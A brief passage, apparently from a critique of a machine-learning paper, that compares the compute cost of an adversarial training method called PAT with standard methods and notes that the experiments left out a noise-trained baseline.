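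PAT takes 100 gradient steps to generate each example, compared with 10 for the standard methods. The experiments did not include a network trained on random noise, which would be the most useful comparison for someone who expects noise but no attackers, because noise training reduces the same average loss with a small fraction of the computation.
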